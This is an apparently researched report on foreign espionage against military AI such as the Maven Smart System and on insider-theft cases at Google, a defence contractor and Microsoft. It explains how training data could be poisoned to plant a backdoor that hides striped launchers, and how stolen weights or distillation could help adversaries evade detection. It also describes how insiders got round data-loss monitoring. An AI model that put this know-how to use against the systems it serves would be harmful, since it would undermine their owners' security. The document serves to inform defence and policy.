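# Foreign espionage and influence over military and surveillance AI, and the measures against them

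## What foreign services can steal or change in a military or surveillance AI system

Armed forces and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more video, imagery and intercepted messages than people could watch or read. Private companies build many of these systems from commercial AI models, cloud computing and ordinary cameras. A foreign intelligence service that wants to learn what an army sees, or disrupt its targeting, can therefore go after the army itself, the companies that write the software, train the model or run the servers, or a single engineer at any of those companies.

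Foreign interference can harm a military or surveillance AI system in three ways. The first is a loss of secrets, in which a foreign service copies something such as surveillance footage, a list of targets or the model itself. The system keeps working as before, so its owner may not notice for a long time, and nobody can take the copy back. The second is a loss of correct behaviour, in which someone changes the system so that it gives wrong answers, perhaps only in situations the attacker has picked. The attacker doesn't need to take any data out to do this. The third is a loss of control, in which an outside party gains the power to decide whether the system runs, who sees its results or what its users may do with it. This can happen without a break-in, because a supplier may already hold that power by contract, and a government may have legal power over the supplier. Covert influence is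 hidden steering from abroad, whether of the system or of the people and firms behind it.

A defence against one of these harms may be useless against another. Encrypting a file does not protect it from a supplier that holds the key, and a background check on a programmer will not reveal a fault in the data.

### The parts of Maven

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, is a useful example because so much about it is public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest open account. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took its place soon afterwards and now supplies the Maven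 Smart System.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

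In rough outline, a Maven targeting session begins with data from drones, satellites and other sources flowing onto a single digital map. AI models trained to recognise objects in images mark possible targets with a yellow box. An analyst checks the label and selects the target, and the software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. CSIS's account of Maven records no foreign intrusion into it, so the dangers are what this design would allow a foreign service to do.

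First, a foreign service can steal or change the data that sensors collect. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. A service that could read these feeds would learn where the Americans were looking and, perhaps more usefully, where they were not. One that could write to them might insert a false radar track or delete a real one. Merging the sources gives some protection, since a drone picture can contradict a forged radar return, but it also means that one bad feed reaches everyone who uses Maven's map. Anyone who breaks into a police camera network can likewise see what the police see, as Iran found with Tehran's street cameras.

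The models that draw the yellow boxes learn what a missile launcher or a lorry looks like from training data, which are large sets of labelled example images. Stolen training data would show an adversary which of its vehicles the Americans had good pictures of, and from what angles. Altered training data would be worse. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. One possible aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. If someone added a few hundred pictures of launchers with a certain stripe on the roof, all labelled as lorries, the finished model might recognise launchers well in every test but miss the ones with the stripe. Congress has legislated against this risk. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US Defence Policy Bill*, describes a section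 that orders the Pentagon to set up a framework against the theft of, and tampering with, training data.

Training turns those examples into model weights, often billions of numbers, which are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. An adversary with the weights of one of Maven's vision models could photograph its own launchers under different nets and paints, run the pictures through the model on its own computers, and keep whichever disguise prevented the model from detecting the launchers. It could repeat this thousands of times without the Americans knowing. Someone able to change the file could also plant a backdoor without touching the training data.

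Maven also contains a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text. Users can ask it questions in plain English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In the first months of 2026 this model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, which had been selling it to the public before Palantir brought it onto classified networks. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that military use of such commercial models gives adversaries more ways to attack, and lists three that need no access to the weights. An attacker who can only query a model may be able to tell whether a particular record was in its training data, recover pieces of that data from its answers, or train a copy on its outputs, which is called distillation. An outsider cannot query the copy on a classified network, but *Mind the Gap* argues that an adversary can practise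 on a similar model, because the commercial models underlying military versions are open to anyone. How useful that practice is depends on how much the military version differs from the public one, which is hard to judge from outside. Although the Pentagon has done the opposite, the paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI and commercial models completely separate.

The ordinary software around the models deserves as much concern as the models themselves. It combines the feeds, ranks the weapons and controls what each user may open. An attacker would not need to understand machine learning to change the rankings or permissions. Maven also takes in detections from other companies' AI systems, so a weakness in one of those could affect Maven too. Another Maven tool helps officials decide which intelligence they may release to allies, then sends the approved material automatically,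 so a small change to its rules could cause a leak. Customers may know little about how such software works. According to Toh, the Army's chief technology officer found that a different product, a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and others, was a "black box", and that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army now says it has dealt with the problems.

An administrator with enough rights over a server can often reach an AI system's data, weights and software together, which makes the cloud an efficient place to attack. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said at the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. Government ownership helps with control,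 though contractor staff would still work inside the buildings. Outsiders can also gain control through hardware. Feith's 2026 testimony to Congress, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, gives the example of Deye, a Chinese maker of inverters (devices that convert electrical current), which in 2024, during a commercial dispute, remotely disabled equipment it had sold abroad. Data centres contain a lot of power equipment from long international supply chains.

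An insider is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, knowingly or not, and the number of authorised Maven users has doubled within a year. A user recruited by a foreign service could copy what is on the screen, approve a bad target or reject a good one. Automation makes each approval more consequential. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, a piece for the defence publisher Janes, understood from conversations with Palantir that once an operator approves a target, the software can complete the link from sensor to weapon by itself. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A foreign service has far fewer people to recruit from in such a small cell, but a recruit would also have far fewer colleagues who might notice something wrong.

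The last target is the supplying company itself, rather than its products. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, which, in Toh's view, discourages the military from learning to do the work itself. A customer in that position depends on the owner's goodwill and on anyone who can put pressure on the owner, such as an investor, a large foreign customer or a government that could close one of its factories. The Pentagon lost Google as a partner in 2018, although no foreign power or secrecy was involved. The dependence is clearer with the language model. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adapting other models to classified networks was slow.

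### Why spies now look to private companies

Several of these parts began as commercial products. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee examined this shift of sensitive technology from government to private companies. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified at a hearing that Legis1, a congressional news service, listed for 2 September. He argued that much of the most sensitive American technology was in government laboratories, military sites and classified programmes during the Cold War and even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that a great deal of it is now in AI companies, start-ups, chip factories, cloud platforms and drone makers, whose employees travel, publish and change jobs.

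Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, had made the same point to the committee on 21 July, saying that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets now include private firms in particular. Part of the motive is to save time and money. *25 Years After 9/11*, Jones's written testimony for the July hearing, describes Chinese cyber operations against companies and universities as a way to skip the long and costly research phase of a new technology.

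Feith recalls that Soviet spies got into even the tightly guarded Manhattan Project. But government laboratories have guards, classification rules and counterintelligence officers to find and stop foreign spies, whereas start-ups leave security to their founders. Feith calls the moment when such a company begins to matter the "counterintelligence threshold". A prototype suddenly works, or a small space company becomes central to military communications, and a firm that security officials had no reason to know six months earlier holds something Chinese intelligence wants. He says Washington has no systematic way of noticing this and tends to find out when the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

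He proposes that the government first offer such firms threat intelligence, a named contact and voluntary security assessments, and impose firmer obligations only once a company receives classified information or sensitive contracts. He does not want to turn every promising start-up into a classified contractor.

H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, told the July hearing that counterintelligence "has lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew money and attention away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, suspects the cause is organisational. In his published opening statement for the September hearing, he asked whether a decentralised system lets the interests of separate agencies set the strategy. His committee had already put forward a reform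 bill in 2025, complaining of years of ignored recommendations (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). Its 2026 review proposes, among other things, making counterintelligence a formal career in government. Defense One reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum technology.

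This testimony calls for some caution because the witnesses were mostly former officials arguing for policies they already favoured, such as tighter controls on chip exports, and they gave examples rather than rates. Feith opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a stolen American model to knock out US military networks. The real cases he cites against AI companies are smaller. A former Google engineer, Leon Ding, was convicted of stealing confidential documents, and the White House attributed a distillation campaign mainly to China. Neither case was a theft of a leading model's weights. At a separate hearing of the House committee on China in June, some witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures, according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Crawford acknowledged that the present structure may be the best one can expect.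 The claim that the target has moved is better supported than the claim that the defences are failing, since anyone can check the first by looking at who supplies Maven.

### The usual defences

Governments rely on a handful of measures, most of them older than AI.

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information, normally after investigating that person's past, finances and foreign ties. It is a judgment about the person at the time of the decision, so it cannot establish what they will do later or whether the code they work on is sound.

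In the United States, the check on a company's owners is called foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It tests whether a foreign interest could direct a contractor that handles classified work. It doesn't vet individual employees, so a company with an entirely American board can pass and still employ someone who steals from it.

Excluding a supplier is a less targeted measure. Congress can bar a product by name, as it did when it moved to keep intelligence agencies from using the Chinese model DeepSeek. The Pentagon can also declare a supply-chain risk, which in US procurement law means the risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts a system through its supplier. In 2026 it applied the label to Anthropic, an American company, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Prior (2026) reported in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*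 that a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August.

Certification is a formal finding that an organisation or system meets a written security standard. The Pentagon uses it to decide which contractors may hold sensitive information on their own networks. A certificate shows only that the standard's requirements were met, and a standard written for office computers may not cover poisoned training data.

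Protecting weights means limiting who can reach the file, from which machines, and how much data can leave them. RAND, an American research organisation, grades such protection from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker it should stop. Even the top grade would not help against a backdoor that was already in the model when its weights were secured.

The remaining option is to test the model itself by giving it many inputs and checking the outputs. The same defence bill that dealt with DeepSeek requires intelligence agencies to develop testing standards for widely available models. Testing catches ordinary errors well enough, but a backdoor is harder to find because the tester does not know the trigger and may never try it.

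### Foreign to whom

Each of these measures depends on who counts as foreign, and every government defines that from its own position. American witnesses describe China as the main thief of technology. China's government is similarly suspicious of foreign companies in China. According to The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, China's 2023 revision of its Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of state secrets and made it possible to raid foreign firms and academic partnerships. Jones's testimony describes Iran as a source of cyberattacks and disinformation against the United States. Iran has also been a target, since American forces used Maven against it and Israel reportedly gathered intelligence from cameras in Tehran. Israel has reason to fear for its own systems too. In Gaza, its army used AI tools such as Lavender and Gospel, which run on personal data that its enemies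 would want, and it has relied on an American company, Microsoft, for cloud computing.

European states are perhaps in the most awkward position, because the outsider they suspect is an ally. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, and that September the British government announced a partnership with Palantir on military AI, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the online encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. American ownership rules treat British and French parent companies as foreign interests, as they do Chinese ones. Feith asks who could switch off Chinese inverters from abroad. A British official asking the same about Maven would have to start with Palantir and the US government.

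## Two thefts from inside companies: Google and a Californian defence contractor

Insiders can steal a company's files using the laptop and password it gave them, without breaking into its network. Two cases in American courts in 2026 show how insiders took technical files from firms working on AI. In one, a Google engineer copied designs for the data centres that train the company's models, and tried to build a business in China while still working at Google. In the other, North Koreans got remote jobs at American companies under stolen names, and someone overseas used the scheme to reach export-controlled files at a defence contractor.

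### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, known to colleagues as Leon, moved from China to California at 23, earned a master's degree there and worked for two chip-design firms before Google hired him in 2019. The Wire China, a business news site that covered his trial, describes him as a diligent note-taker who used the Notes app on his company MacBook for everything from technical records to a summary of a self-help book.

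Ding wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the calculation in AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the software that manages them and the models that run on them. Google restricted its most sensitive documents to staff, including Ding, whose duties related to them.

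On 21 May 2022 he began copying text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading the PDFs to his personal Google account. He uploaded 129 of them on the first day and continued until the following spring. The government put the total at more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the Justice Department's revised charges of February 2025. By the hearings of 2026 its count had reached 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

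The documents covered Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, as well as its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help a rival build a facility to train large models, but would not give it a copy of any model Google had already trained.

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, one of which rejected him for lack of experience in GPU research. In May 2022, the month he made his first uploads, he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. Rongshu soon offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. That August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that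 once a person had left the job, their knowledge was not. He was still working for Google at the time and had already uploaded hundreds of the documents.

Ding was in China from late October to late March and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and was running his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, invested in Zhisuan in return for a 7 per cent stake. Prosecutors said that Ding got into the programme with a false reference, sent from an email account he had opened in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him. In November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and he circulated a company document that week with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" about Google's computing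 platform.

### Why Google's controls missed him

The indictment describes Google's many security controls: guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, staff training, logs of file transfers and a database that compared employees' movements with their network activity. Trial testimony described these controls less favourably. Prosecutors had a reason to present them well in the indictment, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

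Google's data-loss prevention software, which watches files leaving company machines, should have stopped the uploads. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the details the software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the internal folder a document came from. Only a PDF of an employee's notes remained. The software also had to record six million uploads and downloads a day. If it raised a false alarm for only one in 10,000, the security team would have 600 to check each day.

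Google also compared where employees scanned their badges with where their laptops connected to the network. During his trips to China in late 2023, Ding left his badge with his intern, who scanned it at the office door. Google could have seen from his laptop's address that he was in China, but it did not flag the mismatch. The intern told the court that employees had often swiped badges for one another since Google began requiring them to return to the office that year. If so, the badge records no longer reliably showed who was in the building. Another rule automatically limited network access for staff visiting China, North Korea or Iran, but it evidently did not stop Ding from uploading more files on 2 December, when he was probably in China.

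Google did detect those December uploads, 66 files sent to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, and the investigators suspected that Ding planned to change jobs and take colleagues with him. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said that he had no other job and no plan to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted any Google files he held, and Fuller closed the case.

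Ding then downloaded the earlier files from his cloud account to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone whose identity is not public told Google about the Beijing pitch. Investigators searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The records already existed when Fuller interviewed him, so a longer search on 8 December would probably have exposed the theft.

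Google cut off Ding's network access within an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific".

### A conviction for theft, but not for espionage

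A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied on Ding's plans to work with two state-controlled organisations and on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

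All of that evidence came from the second half of 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. Judge Vince Chhabria said in May that it was "too great a leap" to infer from it what Ding had intended the previous spring. The government pointed to the download of December 2023, when he was seeking state customers. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could be a new theft. At the next hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a new theft.

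On 20 August the judge threw out Ding's convictions for economic espionage and upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He found that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

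On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In an earlier case, according to the Justice Department, Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, and he later worked for Uber, an American rival.

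The government is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

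Ding is a thief who hoped to sell to the Chinese state, but no court ruling now in force treats him as its agent. It is unclear how much damage he did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google did not detect it for a year and a half.

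The espionage charges failed on the question of what Ding intended when he copied Google's designs, but his intent need not matter much to a company's security team. If Zhisuan had won the state customers it was pursuing, the designs could have reached the Chinese government regardless.

### Employees who were someone else

North Korea has sent thousands of programmers to find remote work under false names. Their wages help fund its weapons programmes despite international sanctions, and US agencies estimate that one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year. One group used the identities of at least 80 real Americans to place such workers at more than 100 American companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* has the fullest account.

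The worker applied for a job under a stolen identity. Accomplices in the United States had set up shell companies, such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, whose websites and bank accounts made the applicant look like part of a legitimate American business. The employer posted a laptop to what it believed was the new employee's home. An accomplice lived there and often kept laptops from many other companies, which is why investigators call such places laptop farms.

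The accomplice plugged the laptop into a KVM switch, a device that lets someone elsewhere see its screen and control it. The worker could then do the job from abroad while the laptop stayed on an American internet connection. Wages went into the shell companies' accounts, and the accomplices sent much of the money overseas.

Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed the American side. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean, and he supervised at least five others who together kept hundreds of laptops at home. One of them was Zhenxing Wang, also of New Jersey. The scheme brought in more than $5 million, of which the Americans kept nearly $700,000, and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

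Most of these workers were after wages, but one of the victims, a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, also lost data. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas remotely accessed a company laptop and its files. The stolen material included technical data marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict exports of American military technology. The Justice Department has not named the contractor or said what the files described. In its announcements, it does not mention classified material or say whether the data reached North Korea's weapons engineers.

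The Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025) lists a "cleared defense contractor" among the victims, apparently the same firm. A cleared contractor has government approval for classified work. That approval covers the company and the people who need access to secrets, but it doesn't establish the identity of every programmer the company hires for other tasks.

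A clearance may not have helped with one of the accomplices either. The Stack's *DoJ says US soldier with "secret" clearance took money* reports, from the indictment, that a serving American soldier with a Secret clearance hosted laptops for the group at home in California. The soldier's name is not public, and the ten people charged by name in the Massachusetts case in 2025 were two men from New Jersey and eight Chinese and Taiwanese nationals, so no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, someone the government had judged fit to handle secrets was helping foreign workers hide from their employers.

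In April 2026 the department announced sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and seven years and eight months for Zhenxing Wang. Both had pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to launder money, and Kejia Wang also to conspiring to commit identity theft. The other eight defendants, all overseas, remained at large. The sentences are many times longer than Ding's, although neither man was convicted of espionage or of stealing military data.

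In June 2025 the Justice Department reported searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. It also announced charges against four North Koreans over the theft of more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency. According to the indictment, one of them worked for a company in Atlanta under a stolen identity and took about $740,000 by altering the source code of two of his employer's programs. Nobody has alleged anything similar at the Californian contractor, but someone hired under a false identity and allowed to edit a weapon's software could damage it in much the same way, without stealing any files.

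### The checks that could have caught them

Meeting the North Korean workers in person would probably have exposed them. Checking their papers was much less useful, because they used the names of real Americans whose records were in order. The group also sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security, the tax service and the Social Security Administration, so the government records an employer relied on could also be false. References could be unreliable too. In a related case, a worker at a Serbian company recommended a new colleague who, prosecutors say, was another North Korean. Video calls help less than they used to, because Microsoft has found such workers using AI to alter photographs on stolen documents and disguise their voices.

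A contractor could require new staff to collect their laptops in person and have someone check their faces against their identification. This would be inconvenient for a company that hires all over the country, but it seems worthwhile for one that holds export-controlled designs. The delivery address is also a clue, but each employer sees only its own laptop going to an ordinary house, not the dozens of others already there. Delivery firms, banks and the FBI are better placed to spot that pattern.

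None of this would have stopped Ding, whose name, degrees and previous jobs were all genuine. Even a clearance investigation when he joined in 2019 would have found little that mattered, because Rongshu's offer came three years later. Google's employment agreement barred him from outside work related to its business, but the company depended on him to report it. A dishonest employee can lie under a disclosure rule, but investigators can then compare what he reported with public information, and there was plenty about Ding. The day after his pitch, MiraclePlus published a biography that gave his name, his company and his work at Google. Two weeks later, Fuller asked him about other jobs and accepted his answer.

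Limits on access would have helped in both cases, though more at the contractor. Ding needed some of the documents for his work. Google could have made him read them on a system that blocked copying, but this would have inconvenienced every engineer who takes notes. Companies have stronger reasons to accept that inconvenience for model weights, which are far more compact than the know-how for a data centre and can be run as soon as someone has copied them. The contractor had an easier choice. If it had kept its export-controlled files on machines in its own buildings, a person controlling a laptop from abroad would have needed another way in to open them.

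Monitoring for bulk copying comes closest to a check that works on anyone, because it doesn't depend on an employee's identity or motives. Google's software relied on details of a document's author and origin, which Ding's copying had removed. Counting the files sent out would have been cruder but harder to evade. An engineer who sends 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day, and hundreds more over the next two months, should be asked why, whatever the files contain. Google could also have blocked uploads to personal accounts from company laptops, as stricter employers do.

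The North Korean method exposes a gap even here. A KVM switch sends the laptop's screen to the remote worker, who can record it on another machine, page by page. The employer's software logs someone reading documents but detects no file leaving the network. To catch the theft, it would have to detect that a new programmer was reading far more than the job required, which is harder than counting uploads.

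### Whether to vet people by nationality

Some security officials see the case of Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a reason to vet people with ties to China more closely. A Chinese recruiter found him, a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post, and he applied to one of the talent programmes that the FBI believes encourage Chinese nationals to steal foreign technology. Few other governments try to recruit engineers abroad on this scale. Supporters of closer vetting add that the Chinese government can put pressure on people whose families still live in China, even if those people don't want to help it.

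A rule that treated Chinese origin as a warning sign would have picked out Ding along with more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, so it would have given Google no particular reason to look at him first. The research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China, against 37 per cent in the United States. If the rule drove some of these researchers away, the United States would lose their work and China might gain it.

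The Justice Department had previously brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin under the China Initiative, which began in 2018. The Wire China describes most of those prosecutions as failures. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of hiding Chinese ties from a funding agency, then dropped the case in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A judge had acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee a few months earlier. Rights groups criticised the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022.

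Ding also alleged bias in court, arguing that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off his jury, but Chhabria rejected the claim (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). His acquittal on the espionage counts is more relevant to vetting. The judge found that the government had not proved whom Ding meant to help, even though it had his private messages, his business plans and three weeks of trial to make its case. The evidence of what he did with the files was strong enough to convince both the jury and the judge. An official deciding whether to hire someone has far less evidence to judge that person's intentions.

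Screening by nationality would have been even less useful against the North Korean scheme, because the workers were American on paper. The two men in prison are US nationals, and the soldier, if the allegation is right, was serving in the US armed forces with a clearance at the time. Export law, which covered the contractor's files, already distinguishes between people by status, but it treats permanent residents much like citizens, so it would not have kept Ding out once he had his green card. Nationals of close US allies have also been involved in thefts. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* concerns a man working in Arizona who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs.

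Critics of vetting by nationality would rather monitor what employees do and limit what they can access. Google had adopted that approach more fully than most companies and still needed a tip from outside, so the critics can't claim that it works by itself. But better rules can improve it, whereas knowing where an engineer was born will never help a company detect that he has started uploading files. Companies can also check for foreign ties by asking every employee about second jobs, foreign funding and talent programmes, and investigating those whose answers turn out to be false. Google's restriction on network access from China applied to anyone who travelled there, regardless of birthplace. Proper enforcement would have reduced what Ding could access from Beijing without putting his Chinese-born colleagues in California under suspicion.

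## Microsoft's "digital escorts" and the limits of security clearance

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. It satisfied the department's rules by having Americans with security clearances enter the engineers' commands for them. People in the industry called these Americans "digital escorts". ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

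The engineers worked on cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, firewalls and software that store and process a customer's data. Military AI runs on servers too, so its security depends partly on the people who maintain them. ProPublica did not report that anyone had tampered with AI running on this infrastructure, which was not itself an AI system. The case is also an unusually good test of clearances, because a clearance was the main qualification for the escort job.

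### How an escorted session worked

If a firewall in the Pentagon's cloud needed updating, for example, an engineer in China would file an online ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States would pick up the ticket and meet the engineer on a Microsoft Teams call, where the engineer would briefly describe the job and send the commands. The engineer never touched the federal system directly, so the escort pasted the commands into it, usually after little inspection.

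An escort could end the session and file a report if something looked wrong. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said the escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal details. That takes only modest technical knowledge, but judging the engineers' commands is much harder. Erickson said that if an engineer sent a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, the escort "would have no idea". A script is a file of commands, and its author can name it anything, so an escort would have to read every line and know the system well enough to predict the effect. Someone who could do that could probably have done much of the engineer's job.

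Few were hired for that ability. In January 2025 Insight Global, a staffing company that worked for Microsoft, advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and specific technical skills were only "nice to have". Many escorts were former soldiers who already had a clearance from their service. Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. One escort on the team told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The same escort expected that someone would eventually discover a malicious update, though perhaps not before it did damage. Insight Global says it checks applicants' technical abilities and trains the people it hires.

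The systems held data at what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive categories below classified. These levels include material that directly supports military operations, and the government has said losing control of such data could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to classified networks, but ProPublica and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's IT, describe the systems as unclassified.

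Microsoft says its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. But their commands ran on the machines that held the data, and they learned in detail how the federal cloud was built and where it was going wrong, which would be valuable knowledge to an intruder.

Later that month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for civilian agencies. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used this cloud, including the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had used it for investigations and lawsuits. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they used no support staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme. If that is right, Microsoft's competitors had found other ways to do the same kind of work.

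### Why Microsoft used escorts

The Pentagon allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this kind of data, but Microsoft employed engineers worldwide, including in China, India and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials about the cloud, recalled that the Defense Department had raised the possibility of hiring American citizens to maintain its systems. He thought this would make the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and he told ProPublica that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

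The idea of escorting came from physical maintenance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, already recommended that a cleared, authorised and "technically qualified" person supervise any uncleared technician working on government premises. A non-expert watching a technician replace a disk in a server room can see much of what is happening, but can tell much less from a page of commands, so technical knowledge matters more when supervising work in the cloud. Microsoft's escorts had security clearances, but many lacked the technical qualification.

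A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they objected to the escort programme before it began, but managers dismissed their concerns. A project manager on the first contract to hire escorts, held by the defence company Lockheed Martin, doubted that the pay would attract people who could spot trouble. In 2024 Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for Insight Global, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, closed the case that August and referred the information to the agency's managers. When ProPublica asked about escorts the following year, a DISA spokesman had trouble finding anyone who had heard of them.

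### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Cloud companies have to give the Pentagon a security plan for protecting its systems. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan Microsoft submitted, dated 28 February 2025. In several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft says that a screened operator will escort any "non-screened personnel" who ask for access.

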